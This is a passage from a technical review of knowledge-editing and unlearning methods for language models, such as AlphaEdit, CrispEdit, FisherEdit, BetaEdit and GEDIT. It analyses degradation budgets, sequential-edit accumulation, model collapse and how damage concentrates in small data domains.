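The forget loss penalises the gap between the model's largest logit and its average logit, which pushes its predictions towards giving every token the same probability. The retention loss enters the training objective with a weight μ, called a multiplier. After a warm-up with a fixed multiplier, each training step updates the model and then the multiplier:

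$$\mu \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\;\mu + \eta\,[L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1+\alpha)L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0)]\big)$$

where η is a step size. If the retention loss is above the ceiling, μ grows and training gives more weight to retention. If it is below, μ shrinks, possibly to zero, and training can concentrate on forgetting. A fixed weight keeps pushing the retention loss down even when it is already low enough, which Entesari and colleagues regard as wasted effort and a source of conflicting gradients.

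The editor specifies α, and training finds the penalty weight, which is the multiplier. At the solution, the multiplier equals the rate at which the gain would increase per additional nat of budget. In the two-parameter example, it would settle at about 10, the weight at which the edit uses exactly the full budget. With a budget a hundred times smaller, it would settle at about 100.

This is less certain to work for a budget as small as 0.0001. The algorithm compares the ceiling with the loss on one batch of retained text at a time. If token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats and a batch has 8,000 independent tokens, the batch mean has a standard error of 0.034 nats. At a base loss of 3.0, the permitted rise is 0.0003 nats, over a hundred times smaller, so each update of μ would mostly reflect which texts were in the batch. Subtracting the base model's loss on the same batch would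 remove most of this noise.

The theory behind the method guarantees a solution at the limit only if both losses are convex in the model's predictions and the editor can choose any predictions. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may fail for a network with a finite set of weights, so the editor still needs to measure the loss after the edit.

Their results are good on one benchmark and mixed on another. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After unlearning a tenth of them, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 0.680 for general utility, up from 0.660, and had the highest forgetting score of the six unlearning methods. But on a benchmark of BBC news articles, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost much of what it was supposed to retain. Its score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five methods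 tested there. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose from 0.430 to 0.452.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the multiplier, because Entesari and colleagues gave every competing method a trade-off weight of 1 and used a new forget loss for their own. A well-tuned fixed weight with the new forget loss might perform as well.

### Projection away from stored activations

A projection restricts the directions of the update and doesn't need a penalty on general text during training. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds such a projection to MEMIT. MEMIT models a feed-forward layer's weight matrix W as a map from input vectors, called keys, to output vectors that each contain a fact. Let the columns of K₀ be keys from general text. A weight change Δ leaves the outputs for these keys unchanged if ΔK₀ = 0, that is, if Δ lies in the null space of K₀.

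Suppose, for example, that keys have three coordinates and the third is zero for all general text. A change that responds only to the third coordinate then has no effect on general text. If the key for the new fact is (1, 0, 1), the editor can still write the fact through the third coordinate, but if the key is (1, 0, 0), the projection removes all of it and the edit is impossible.

AlphaEdit finds the permitted directions as follows:

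1. Collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute K₀K₀ᵀ, a square matrix that has the same null space as K₀ but is much smaller.
2. Find its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of keys, and its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the general-text keys extend along each direction.
3. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01. The projection matrix P keeps only the components along the remaining ones.
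4. Compute the weight change within that subspace.

The final step has a formula much like MEMIT's:

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top P\,\big(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I\big)^{-1}$$

As before, K₁ holds the keys for the new facts and R is the difference between the desired and current outputs. K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method is also designed to protect. The identity matrix I comes from a regularisation term that penalises the size of the change.

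Fang and colleagues prove that a weight change in the exact null space does not alter the layer's outputs for the stored keys. But the 100,000 keys far outnumber the dimensions (14,336 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), so few if any directions are likely to be completely unused. The method therefore needs a cut-off of 0.01 instead of zero. The total squared change in the stored outputs can then be as large as 0.01 times the squared size of the weight change. A large enough weight change can still do harm, so something besides the projection must limit the size of the update.

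AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact to Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9% of edits with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. Specificity, which tests whether neighbouring facts are preserved, was 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. But it was 89.5% before editing, so the projection did not preserve everything. The proof covers only the stored keys, and a neighbouring fact may have a key that is not among them.

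### Projection onto low-curvature directions

CrispEdit, the method of Ikram and colleagues, uses the curvature of the general loss to decide which directions to remove. It starts from their limit on the change in capability loss, which is the loss on a reference dataset, and replaces it with something cheap enough to compute. (Their tolerance ε is an absolute amount, not a relative rise.)

**From Bregman divergence to curvature.** The Bregman divergence removes the slope of the loss at the base model, so the cost of a small change becomes

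$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top G\,\Delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_{\hat y}\, J\big]$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix G combines J, the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, with H_ŷ, the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full curvature matrix also has a term that depends on the model's prediction errors and on how the outputs curve as the weights change. Using the Bregman divergence removes this term at θ0. Unlike the full matrix, G never results in a negative penalty for a weight change.

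With two possible tokens, the output curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. The curvature is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Small changes to the outputs therefore raise the loss most where the model is undecided.

**Making the matrix small enough.** One of the weight matrices that CrispEdit changes in Llama 3 has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million weights. Its part of G would have about 3.4 million billion entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, replaces this with two much smaller matrices:

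$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S = \mathbb{E}[dd^\top]$$

Here a is the input to the layer, d is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's output, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the entire second matrix. A and S together have about 222 million entries. The approximation treats a and d as independent and ignores interactions between layers.

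**Choosing directions with γ.** Each eigenvalue of A ⊗ S is an eigenvalue of A multiplied by an eigenvalue of S. The method ranks these products from largest to smallest, removes the directions with the largest products until those products account for a fraction γ of the total, and keeps the remaining directions.

The product form lets the editor use some directions that a projection based only on inputs would remove. Suppose the eigenvalues of A are 10 and 0.1, and those of S are also 10 and 0.1. The four products are 100, 1, 1 and 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the method removes only the direction with curvature 100, which accounts for 98% of the total. A projection based only on inputs would remove the whole input direction with eigenvalue 10, including a direction with curvature 1 that combines a common input with an output that hardly affects the loss.

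**Projecting each gradient.** Let Q be the gradient of the edit loss for one weight matrix, and let U_out and U_in contain the eigenvectors of S and A. The projected gradient is

$$Q^{\text{proj}} = U_{\text{out}}\big((U_{\text{out}}^\top\, Q\, U_{\text{in}})\odot M\big)U_{\text{in}}^\top$$

The inner matrix product rotates the gradient so that each entry corresponds to one curvature direction. M contains only ones and zeros, and multiplying by it entry by entry (⊙) sets the entries for steep directions to zero. The outer matrices rotate the result back. The rest of training is ordinary fine-tuning. An editor can compute the curvature once and reuse it for later edits.

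Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image network small enough for them to compute its exact curvature. They trained it to read handwritten digits, then tried different projections while fine-tuning it on pictures of clothing. The Gauss-Newton matrix gave nearly as good a trade-off between the two tasks as the exact curvature matrix, and K-FAC came reasonably close to the Gauss-Newton result. Projecting away from the directions of common activations did worse.

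This supports using curvature, but the small experiment recomputed the projection whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%, an advantage the language-model version lacks. For batches of edits to language models, the algorithm computes the curvature only at the base model, where the quadratic approximation is most accurate.

The choice of optimiser may also weaken the projection. The published algorithm projects the gradient before using it to update the weights. The listed optimiser is Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the flat direction in a two-weight model is (2, 1), and the projected gradient points along it. Adam's first step would point along (1, 1), and a tenth of its squared length would lie in the steep direction. If the code follows the published order, Adam can restore some of the steep component that the projection removed.

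### What CrispEdit achieved

The main comparison applies 3,000 edits from ZsRE to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edit scores use the WILD protocol, in which the edited model writes its own answers and another model grades them. Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model answers correctly.

| Score | Before editing | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability, with question context | 2.1 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
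| Reliability, without context | 2.9 | 48.1 | 57.4 |
| MMLU | 69.5 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 45.5 | 76.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.3 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 50.7 | 46.3 | 50.5 |

Each benchmark score comes from 200 examples, so a GSM8K score near 75 has a standard error of about 3 points. CrispEdit's rise from 73.5 to 76.0 is therefore not evidence of improvement, but AlphaEdit's fall of 28 points is far too large to be noise. The average of the five benchmarks falls from 64.2 to 63.8 with CrispEdit and to 46.5 with AlphaEdit. CrispEdit's average drops so little partly because a gain of 2.5 points in mathematics offsets most of a 3-point drop in science. A limit on mean loss allows the same kind of cancellation.

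CrispEdit's advantage in preserving abilities is larger and more consistent than its advantage in edit success. Its 10-point lead in reliability depends on the choice of γ, which was 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets. In a separate comparison of seven values on ZsRE, 0.7 gave the highest reliability, while 0.9 gave 71.2, about the same as AlphaEdit's. These scores seem to come from the same edits as the main comparison. Ikram and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with the settings supplied with a standard editing library.

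Without question context, AlphaEdit was more reliable than CrispEdit on the other two datasets. It scored 50.5 against 38.4 on CounterFact, and 73.9 against 28.4 on WikiBigEdit, a collection of real-world edits to the Wikidata database. CrispEdit also had the easier task of learning all 3,000 edits together. A sequential version of CrispEdit, which receives the edits in groups of 100, scored 71.1 on ZsRE with context and 72.8 without, and 74.0 on GSM8K.

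The method needed little reference text to estimate curvature. With γ = 0.9 on ZsRE, using 10 Wikipedia samples gave a GSM8K score of 57.5, compared with 50.0 for fine-tuning without a projection. With 100 samples the score was 75.0, and with more, up to 100,000, it stayed between 72.0 and 75.5. So finding the steep directions may take much less text than measuring whether an edited model is within a tight budget.

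A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, degraded more. After the ZsRE edits, it kept its GSM8K score, but its IFEval score fell from 48.3 to 32.8 and its ARC-Challenge score from 52.0 to 42.0. Its average across the five benchmarks fell by 12%, so the claim of less than 1% degradation doesn't hold for this model.

### The threshold γ is not a budget

γ determines which directions an edit may use but not how far it may go along them. In the two-parameter example, the steep direction accounts for 99% of the total curvature, so γ = 0.9 removes it and leaves the flat one. A step of length 0.1 in the flat direction costs 0.005 nats, while a step of length 1 costs 0.5 nats. Both satisfy γ = 0.9.

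The experiments on Llama 3 show the same thing. With γ = 0.5, the ZsRE edits did not harm the model's GSM8K score, which was 77.5, but the CounterFact edits lowered it by about 30 points, to 43.5. Raising γ to 0.6 brought the CounterFact score back to 75.0. If γ is raised too far, however, the remaining directions can no longer carry the edits. On ZsRE, reliability fell from 80.5 at γ = 0.7 to 37.8 at γ = 0.99.

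Ikram and colleagues give no numerical value for ε and don't report the capability loss after editing, so they never test the final loss against a stated budget. They say the quadratic constraint offers strict control of capability loss, but their algorithm only projects gradients, taking up to 25 steps and stopping early at a threshold of 0.01, presumably on the edit loss. A method that measured the quadratic term and stopped at the limit might come close to strict control. They leave trust-region methods, which would limit the size of each step, to future work.

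An editor could use weight interpolation to impose the missing budget. The projection would give a good direction for the weight change, and the editor would then scale the change down until the loss on a reference corpus was within the budget.

### Is AlphaEdit too restrictive, or hardly restrictive at all?

Ikram and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit performs worse because it rules out too many changes. They prove that, within one layer, every change in AlphaEdit's exact null space is also in the null space of the Gauss-Newton matrix. If a change doesn't affect the layer's outputs on the reference texts, it can't affect later layers or the loss on those texts. The reverse isn't true, because a change in this layer's outputs may not affect the outputs of later layers. An editor that uses curvature therefore has at least as many safe directions available.

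But the proof concerns exact null spaces, and AlphaEdit uses an approximate one. Ikram and colleagues themselves say that getting good edits requires relaxing its threshold, which makes the null space only a loose approximation. If so, AlphaEdit may restrict edits too little in practice, which would be more consistent with its large losses on the benchmarks than the claim that it is too strict.

*FisherEdit* finds that, at the default threshold, the projection matrix P is close to the identity matrix, which would leave every update unchanged. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions exceed the threshold. Editing without the projection gave almost the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity over most of the tested range of regularisation strengths.

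The strength of the regularisation term, λ, mattered much more. (The AlphaEdit formula above has λ = 1.) With λ = 0.00001, the size of the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and edit scores collapsed. At 0.0001, update size had large temporary spikes, and at 0.001 and above it stayed bounded. These results would make sense if updates still do some harm in every direction because the projection is approximate, and λ limits that harm by limiting the size of the change.

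Using a stricter threshold to remove more directions improved specificity, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. *FisherEdit* attributes the drop to directions that carry both old knowledge and the information needed for the edit, as with g = (1, 0.05) in the two-parameter example.

However, a projection close to the identity can still matter a great deal. Suppose a model has 1,000 directions, one with curvature 10,000 and the rest with curvature 1, and the edit gradient is equal in all of them. Removing the steep direction changes only one diagonal entry of the identity matrix, but it more than triples the gain available from any budget. AlphaEdit removes the few dozen directions that general text uses most, so its projection could matter in the same way.

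The experiment with the projection switched off is stronger evidence, but it measures edit scores rather than general loss. Another result in the same paper also suggests that the projection has an effect. Replacing FisherEdit's penalty with a uniform one gives, in theory, AlphaEdit without its projection. At λ = 0.001, that version had a specificity of 72.2, compared with 75.0 for AlphaEdit with its projection. The standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.3 points or less. If the two runs otherwise used the same settings, the projection raised specificity by nearly 3 points but barely changed efficacy or generalisation.

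An independent reproduction confirms AlphaEdit's scores, except for consistency, but doesn't establish what causes them. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code on the three original models. On Llama 3, after 2,000 CounterFact edits, they measured 99.3% efficacy, against the reported 98.9%, and 69.0% specificity, against 67.9%. For consistency, which compares generated text with a reference, they got 3.4, where the original paper reports 32.4. Their unedited model scored 3.6, so the discrepancy probably comes from how the two teams computed the score, not from damage caused by editing.

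Suresh and Hariharan found that the method's advantage carries over unevenly to newer models, which they attribute to assumptions about architecture in the editing code. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, efficacy was 91.7% and specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. Even on Llama 3 and the other original models, where the method works well, performance was stable only up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000.

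### Penalising sensitive weights instead of forbidding directions

FisherEdit replaces the projection with a penalty on each weight's change:

$$\lambda\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2$$

F_ij measures how sensitive the loss is to one weight. FisherEdit estimates it by averaging the squared gradient of the loss over 1,000 MMLU questions. For a small weight change Δ, the KL divergence from the base model is half of ΔᵀFΔ, where F is now the full Fisher information matrix, which for language models equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. FisherEdit uses only an estimate of this matrix's diagonal. Its penalty therefore approximates the same quadratic measure of drift that CrispEdit uses, but it penalizes changes in steep directions instead of removing them from the edit.

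Each row of the weight change then has its own least-squares formula, so this step needs no gradient training. Estimating F took 18 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took 10.8 hours on the same hardware.

FisherEdit improved edit scores only slightly. After about 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the average of efficacy, generalisation and specificity was 88.8 with FisherEdit and 87.7 with AlphaEdit. When AlphaEdit also used λ = 0.001, its average rose to 88.5, and the remaining 0.3-point gap is about the size of the variation between seeds. FisherEdit led the best AlphaEdit setting by more on Qwen 2.5 (1.9 points) and Olmo 3 (1.0 points). Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose less with FisherEdit than with AlphaEdit, but λ is again a fixed penalty weight and sets no limit on that rise.

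Keeping only the diagonal can miss a steep direction that involves several weights together. Suppose the curvatures are still 100 and 1, as in the earlier example, but the steep direction now raises both weights equally, while the flat one raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The diagonal entries of H are then both 50.5, so a diagonal penalty treats the two weights alike and gives the plain gradient step, with a gain of 0.020 instead of 0.1005. K-FAC can represent many such combinations. It is unclear whether this gives CrispEdit an advantage in practice, because *FisherEdit* discusses CrispEdit but doesn't include it among the twelve methods it tests.

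## How is a budget spent over many edits?

A deployed model may receive thousands of edits one after another, and an editor can check each of them against two different baselines. A per-edit budget compares the new model with the one just before it. A total budget compares it with the base model, however many edits lie in between. If each of 1,000 edits raises the loss by a factor of 1.0001, every one of them passes a per-edit check at ε = 0.0001, but together they multiply the loss by

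$$1.0001^{1000} \approx 1.105$$

That is a rise of 10.5%. A base loss of 3.0 nats becomes about 3.32, and perplexity goes from 20.1 to 27.5.

Similarly, in *FisherEdit*, the 800 edits between the 200th and the 1,000th raised the loss by 1.1% in total. That is eleven times Hewitt and colleagues' loosest budget, although each edit raised the loss by only about 0.0014% on average, close to their tightest.

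To keep the total rise in loss from 1,000 edits within 0.0001 nats, an editor could allow each edit a rise of only 0.0000001 nats. As a rule of thumb, detecting a rise of b nats takes 18/b tokens, so checking a single edit would take about 180 million. Checking the total is therefore easier as well as safer.

### Overlapping edits

Edits that look cheap when made separately to the base model can be expensive together. Under the quadratic cost introduced earlier, the combined cost of K weight changes is

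$$\tfrac12\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)^{\!\top} H \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big) = \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i<j}\Delta_i^\top H\,\Delta_j$$

where c_i is the cost of edit i alone. The second sum depends on how much the edits overlap.

If 100 edits each raise the loss by 0.00001 on their own and don't interact, the second sum is zero and the total increase is 0.001. If they all point the same way, the combined change is 100 times as large as one edit and raises the loss 10,000 times as much, or by 0.1. Even slight overlap adds up, because 100 edits form 4,950 pairs. If each pair overlaps by 1% of the maximum, the total increase is about 0.002, twice what it would be without interaction.

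When all the edits point in the same direction, each one also raises the loss by more than the last. The first raises it by 0.00001 and the hundredth by 0.00199. Someone who tests every edit on a fresh copy of the base model would miss this growth.

### Dividing the budget and deciding when to stop

Suppose an editor wants to make K equal edits within a total budget B. Each edit, made alone, may raise the loss by B/K if the edits don't interact, but only by B/K² if they all point the same way. For 100 edits and a total budget of 0.0001, these limits are 0.000001 and 0.00000001. The gain from an edit grows with the square root of the loss increase it causes, so each edit could achieve a tenth of the gain from a single edit that used the whole budget if the edits don't interact, or a hundredth if they all point the same way.

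The editor rarely knows the overlap in advance, so any fixed share is a guess. Equal shares are also wasteful, since some facts need a larger change than others to cross the success threshold. It makes more sense to give each edit only what it needs and measure the running total against the base model.

An editor who assumes that the running total grows linearly can overestimate how many edits remain. If the edits overlap fully and the budget allows 100, the first 50 use only a quarter of it. The editor might then plan 150 more, when there is room for only 50. Regular checks avoid this, and if a batch takes the model over the limit, the editor can go back to the last version that passed.

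Another option is to return to the base model and solve for all the edits together. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a sequential algorithm that gives exactly the same result as this batch edit. It keeps the original weights and uses them to compute each fact's key and the change in output it needs, so earlier edits don't alter the targets of later ones. This equivalence holds for edits to a single layer, or to several layers with independent objectives. The algorithm removes the extra damage from editing in steps, but a large batch can still exceed the budget.

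### When one edit uses up everything

A limit on each edit is still useful for catching single edits that make a model collapse. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* tested single ROME edits from CounterFact on three models and found 77 that collapsed GPT-2-XL, 85 that collapsed GPT-J and 21 that collapsed Llama-2-7B. The study counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on 50 sentences exceeded 1,000. The worst edit to Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 37 to 7,751 and cut accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68% to 0.1%.

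The study proposed perplexity as a warning sign because the usual locality test could miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2-XL, which attributed an Apple product to Microsoft, passed that test perfectly, but the edited model had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored 55% on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50%. Another edit failed the locality test completely but left perplexity at 68, about where it started.

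However, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 detects only severe degradation. GPT-J started at a perplexity of about 50, so its loss would have to rise by 76% to reach the threshold.

The same study then made 107 sequential edits, using either the edits that had caused collapse or an equal number of ordinary ones. With the first set, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 steps, and ROME on Llama-2-7B reached a perplexity of about 10¹¹. With the ordinary edits, the same method and model ended at about 37.5, compared with 37.25 before editing. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how much budget an editor has spent. If both perplexities were measured on the same texts, even the ordinary edits raised the loss by about 0.002 in relative terms, which is twice the loosest budget of Hewitt and colleagues.

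In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured models' general abilities over longer sequences of edits. On Llama-2-7B, most methods preserved benchmark scores for fewer than 20 edits, while PMET, a relative of MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every input with an empty string or random characters, which Li and colleagues call the muting effect. They also edited Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that larger ones declined more slowly under ROME, but size made no clear difference under MEMIT.

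### Norm growth

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul et al., 2025) traced this kind of decline to two causes in MEMIT and related methods.

The first is that the methods raise the new answer's probability too far. They search for an internal vector that produces the new answer, and typically stop when the answer's probability reaches 95–100%. Llama-3-8B normally recalls a fact it knows with a probability of 49%, but the average for facts edited in by MEMIT is 79%. The remedy is to stop searching as soon as the new answer is the most probable token in every context used for the search. This lowers the average to 41% and cuts the time per edit from 8.7 seconds to 3.3. It should also use less of the budget, because a smaller change in output needs a smaller change in the weights.

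The second cause is that the edited matrices keep growing. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) grew more than tenfold in the edited layers. In this norm, the accumulated change must be at least nine times as large as the original matrix, which is far too large to expect the quadratic approximation to hold.

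In a Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, from which the model makes its prediction. The edited layers contributed less than 4% of the total size of these outputs before editing and 85% afterwards. Later normalisation rescales the whole sum, so it can't restore each layer's original share. Gupta and colleagues argue that the edited layers obscure information the model needs for other tasks.

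Their second remedy adds a penalty to MEMIT's objective:

$$\lambda_n\,\|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2$$

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix and W₀ is the original one. The penalty limits the total change if W₀ remains the base model's matrix throughout, but it limits only the change from each batch if W₀ is reset after every batch.

With both remedies, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7% to 87.5%. Removing the corresponding penalty from AlphaEdit reduced its edit scores to zero, and the model only repeated exclamation marks. This is good evidence that limiting the size of the change matters. But the specificity score with both remedies was only 59.3%, compared with the 89.5% Fang and colleagues measured for the unedited model. Gupta and colleagues describe general performance as maintained, based on six benchmark tasks, so many neighbouring facts seem to have changed without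 much effect on those tasks.

### Small leaks through an approximate null space

AlphaEdit's projection is meant to leave the layer's outputs for general text unchanged. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how far it falls short. They define knowledge leakage as

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|_F$$

where K₀ holds the stored keys, V₀ the original outputs for them and Δ the total weight change so far. Leakage is therefore a total measure, taken against the base model.

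AlphaEdit's null space is only approximate, so each edit leaks a little. With an exact null space, leakage would stay at zero no matter how many edits were made. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no projection.

BetaEdit restores the penalty on changes to the stored outputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it protects earlier edits as well as the original knowledge. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact for Llama-3-8B, with one fact per update. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

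| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

All three methods did well at 300 edits, so a short test would not have revealed the later collapses. Removing either of BetaEdit's two additions also brought efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits. With both in place, the model still scored 57.4 on MMLU after 10,000 edits, but its specificity had fallen from 21.8 to 10.2. The penalty again has a fixed weight, and the method does not stop editing when leakage reaches a chosen limit.

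Liu and colleagues also show that a model tolerates fewer edits when the edits overlap. Their method, like MEMIT, normally works at the subject's last token. When they used the prompt's last token instead, many edits shared the same word, such as "is". Efficacy on Llama-3-8B was 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model had collapsed by 2,000. With the subject's last token, efficacy was still 95.6% after 2,000 edits. They expect similar trouble when several edits concern the same subject.

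Protecting earlier edits leaves less room for later ones. *MetaKE* (2026) notes that its own guarantee may weaken as constraints from past edits occupy more directions. If every protected edit needed its own direction, 10,000 edits would take up about 70% of the 14,336 directions in Llama-3-8B.

### Spending more on hard edits

In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, the three BetaEdit researchers and others vary the strength of protection from one edit to the next. Their method, GEDIT, starts from a quantity called editability. For MEMIT it is

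$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{\mu}\,k^\top C_0^{-1} k, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$$

where k is the key of the new fact and μ is the strength of protection. Editability is high when the key points in a direction that general text rarely uses. For a single edit, the layer's output moves by a fraction ℰ/(1 + ℰ) of the desired change.

Suppose one edit has an editability of 2 and another 0.1, with the same μ. The first gets 67% of its desired change and the second only 9%. GEDIT chooses μ separately for each edit so that editability always equals a set value. If that value were 2, GEDIT would cut μ twentyfold for the harder edit, which would then also get 67%. It follows from MEMIT's formula that the harder edit would disturb the stored outputs 20 times as much as the easier one, measured by squared change, if the two desired changes are equally large. GEDIT therefore gives more of the budget to harder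 edits.

GEDIT also blocks all changes along the directions that general text uses most. In tests with 10,000 sequential edits, this blocking and GEDIT's adaptive strength helped other methods too. Adding only the blocking to AlphaEdit raised its efficacy on Llama-3-8B from zero to 77.8%. Adding only the adaptive strength delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from about 2,000 edits to about 5,000.

The number of facts in each update also matters. HSE, a method that protects earlier edits, reached 26.7% efficacy on GPT-J when it wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts one at a time and 82.4% when it wrote them in batches of 20. Gupta and colleagues made their 10,000 edits in 100 updates, so their results aren't directly comparable with BetaEdit's, which took 10,000 updates.

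One GEDIT result casts doubt on using leakage as a budget. At some stages of editing, GEDIT changed the stored outputs more than HSE did but preserved unrelated facts better. The researchers attribute this to GEDIT's protection of the most heavily used directions. Two models with equal leakage may therefore have degraded by different amounts, which only a direct measurement of loss or behaviour would show. GEDIT's theory covers only single edits, and its fixed target for editability does not limit the total over many edits.

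### Does the number of edits grow with the square root of width?

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a formula for how many edits a model can take:

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)}$$

Here d is the model's width, the number of coordinates in its internal vectors. Guo assumes that the model stores α > 1 features per dimension, so their keys can't all be perpendicular, and that the typical overlap between two keys is c/√d. An edit of size η to one feature then disturbs the others by roughly ηc/√d, and the factor 1 − 1/α accounts for the features that a correction can protect. Guo adds up this disturbance over independent rank-one edits until it reaches a tolerance τ. For Llama-2-7B, the formula gives about 13 edits.

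The square root comes from adding the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. If the edits are independent, as the thesis assumes, their disturbances partly cancel and the total grows with √K instead of K. Using the variance stated in the thesis's own proof, the limit becomes

$$K = \frac{\tau^2 d}{c^2\eta^2(1-1/\alpha)}$$

This is about 85 edits for Llama-2-7B, and it grows in proportion to width, not to its square root.

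Guo tested the formula on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-2-7B. It predicts limits of 4.7, 6.2, 9.1 and 12.8 edits, and the reported limits are 5, 6, 9 and 13, with uncertainties of 1 or 2. The reported limits fit a square root better than direct proportion, which would put GPT-2 Small between 2 and 3. But Guo chose the tolerance of 0.1 to match the point where models measurably forget facts, and tolerances from 0.05 to 0.15 would give 6 to 19 edits for Llama-2-7B. The close match is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

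The observed decline was also gradual. Llama-2-7B edited with ROME retained 90.8% of 5,000 trivia facts after 10 edits, 84.1% after 15 and 58.1% after 50. For MEMIT, which edited three layers, the theory predicts 38 edits, but retention fell below 90% between 15 and 25 edits.

The formula fits other experiments less well. In the 2024 study of collapse, the same model's score on a different trivia test fell only from 18.6% to 17.3% after 107 ordinary ROME edits. The two studies used different questions and perhaps different settings, but such a small drop is hard to reconcile with losing over 40% of known facts after 50 edits.

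The assumption about keys is doubtful too. GEDIT found that the keys in Llama-3-8B and GPT-J are concentrated in relatively few directions, so edits in other directions should do less harm. The keys also have more coordinates than the model's width (14,336 against 4,096 in Llama-3-8B), and using the larger number would nearly double the predicted limit.

Guo acknowledges that the formula describes an expected total, and that a particular sequence of edits may exceed it harmlessly or fail sooner. But elsewhere in the thesis, Guo says that no engineering trick can preserve both locality and generalisation beyond the limit. How serious this limit is depends on the tolerance. *KLOD* (2026) applied up to 150,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE, using a method that penalises changes to predictions outside the edit. After 150,000 edits, reliability was still about 90, but locality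 had fallen to about 60, from over 85 after 3,000 edits. Two competing methods ended with locality of roughly 30 and 10.

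## What can a model lose while staying within the budget?

A degradation budget limits average loss, so an edited model can stay within it and still become much worse at something that takes up little of the reference corpus. With a base loss of 3.0 nats and ε = 0.0001, the average may rise by 0.0003 nats per token. Suppose that organic chemistry makes up 0.1% of the tokens and that an edit changes nothing else. The loss on chemistry can then rise by

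$$\frac{0.0003}{0.001} = 0.3 \text{ nats}$$

before the model exceeds the budget. Perplexity on chemistry would be 35% higher, since e^0.3 is about 1.35. If the base loss on chemistry is also 3.0, this is a relative rise of 10%, a thousand times ε.

Real training data includes domains this small. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, give the proportions of the mix behind the OLMo-2 language models: 95.4% web pages, 2.1% code, 2.1% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics and 0.1% Wikipedia. If a reference corpus had the same proportions and all the damage fell on one domain, the three budgets would allow the following rises in that domain's loss, with the rise in perplexity in brackets:

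| Domain | Share | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.1% | 0.14 nats (15%) | 0.014 nats (1.4%) | 0.0014 nats (0.1%) |
| Mathematics | 0.6% | 0.5 nats (65%) | 0.05 nats (5%) | 0.005 nats (0.5%) |
| Wikipedia | 0.1% | 3 nats (twentyfold) | 0.3 nats (35%) | 0.03 nats (3%) |

These figures aren't upper limits, because improvements on some text can offset degradation on other text. If the loss on everything except chemistry fell by 0.0003 nats, the loss on chemistry could rise by 0.6 nats instead of 0.3. And if the corpus contains no Welsh, a model could lose all its ability in Welsh and still stay within the budget.

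### Damage close to the edit

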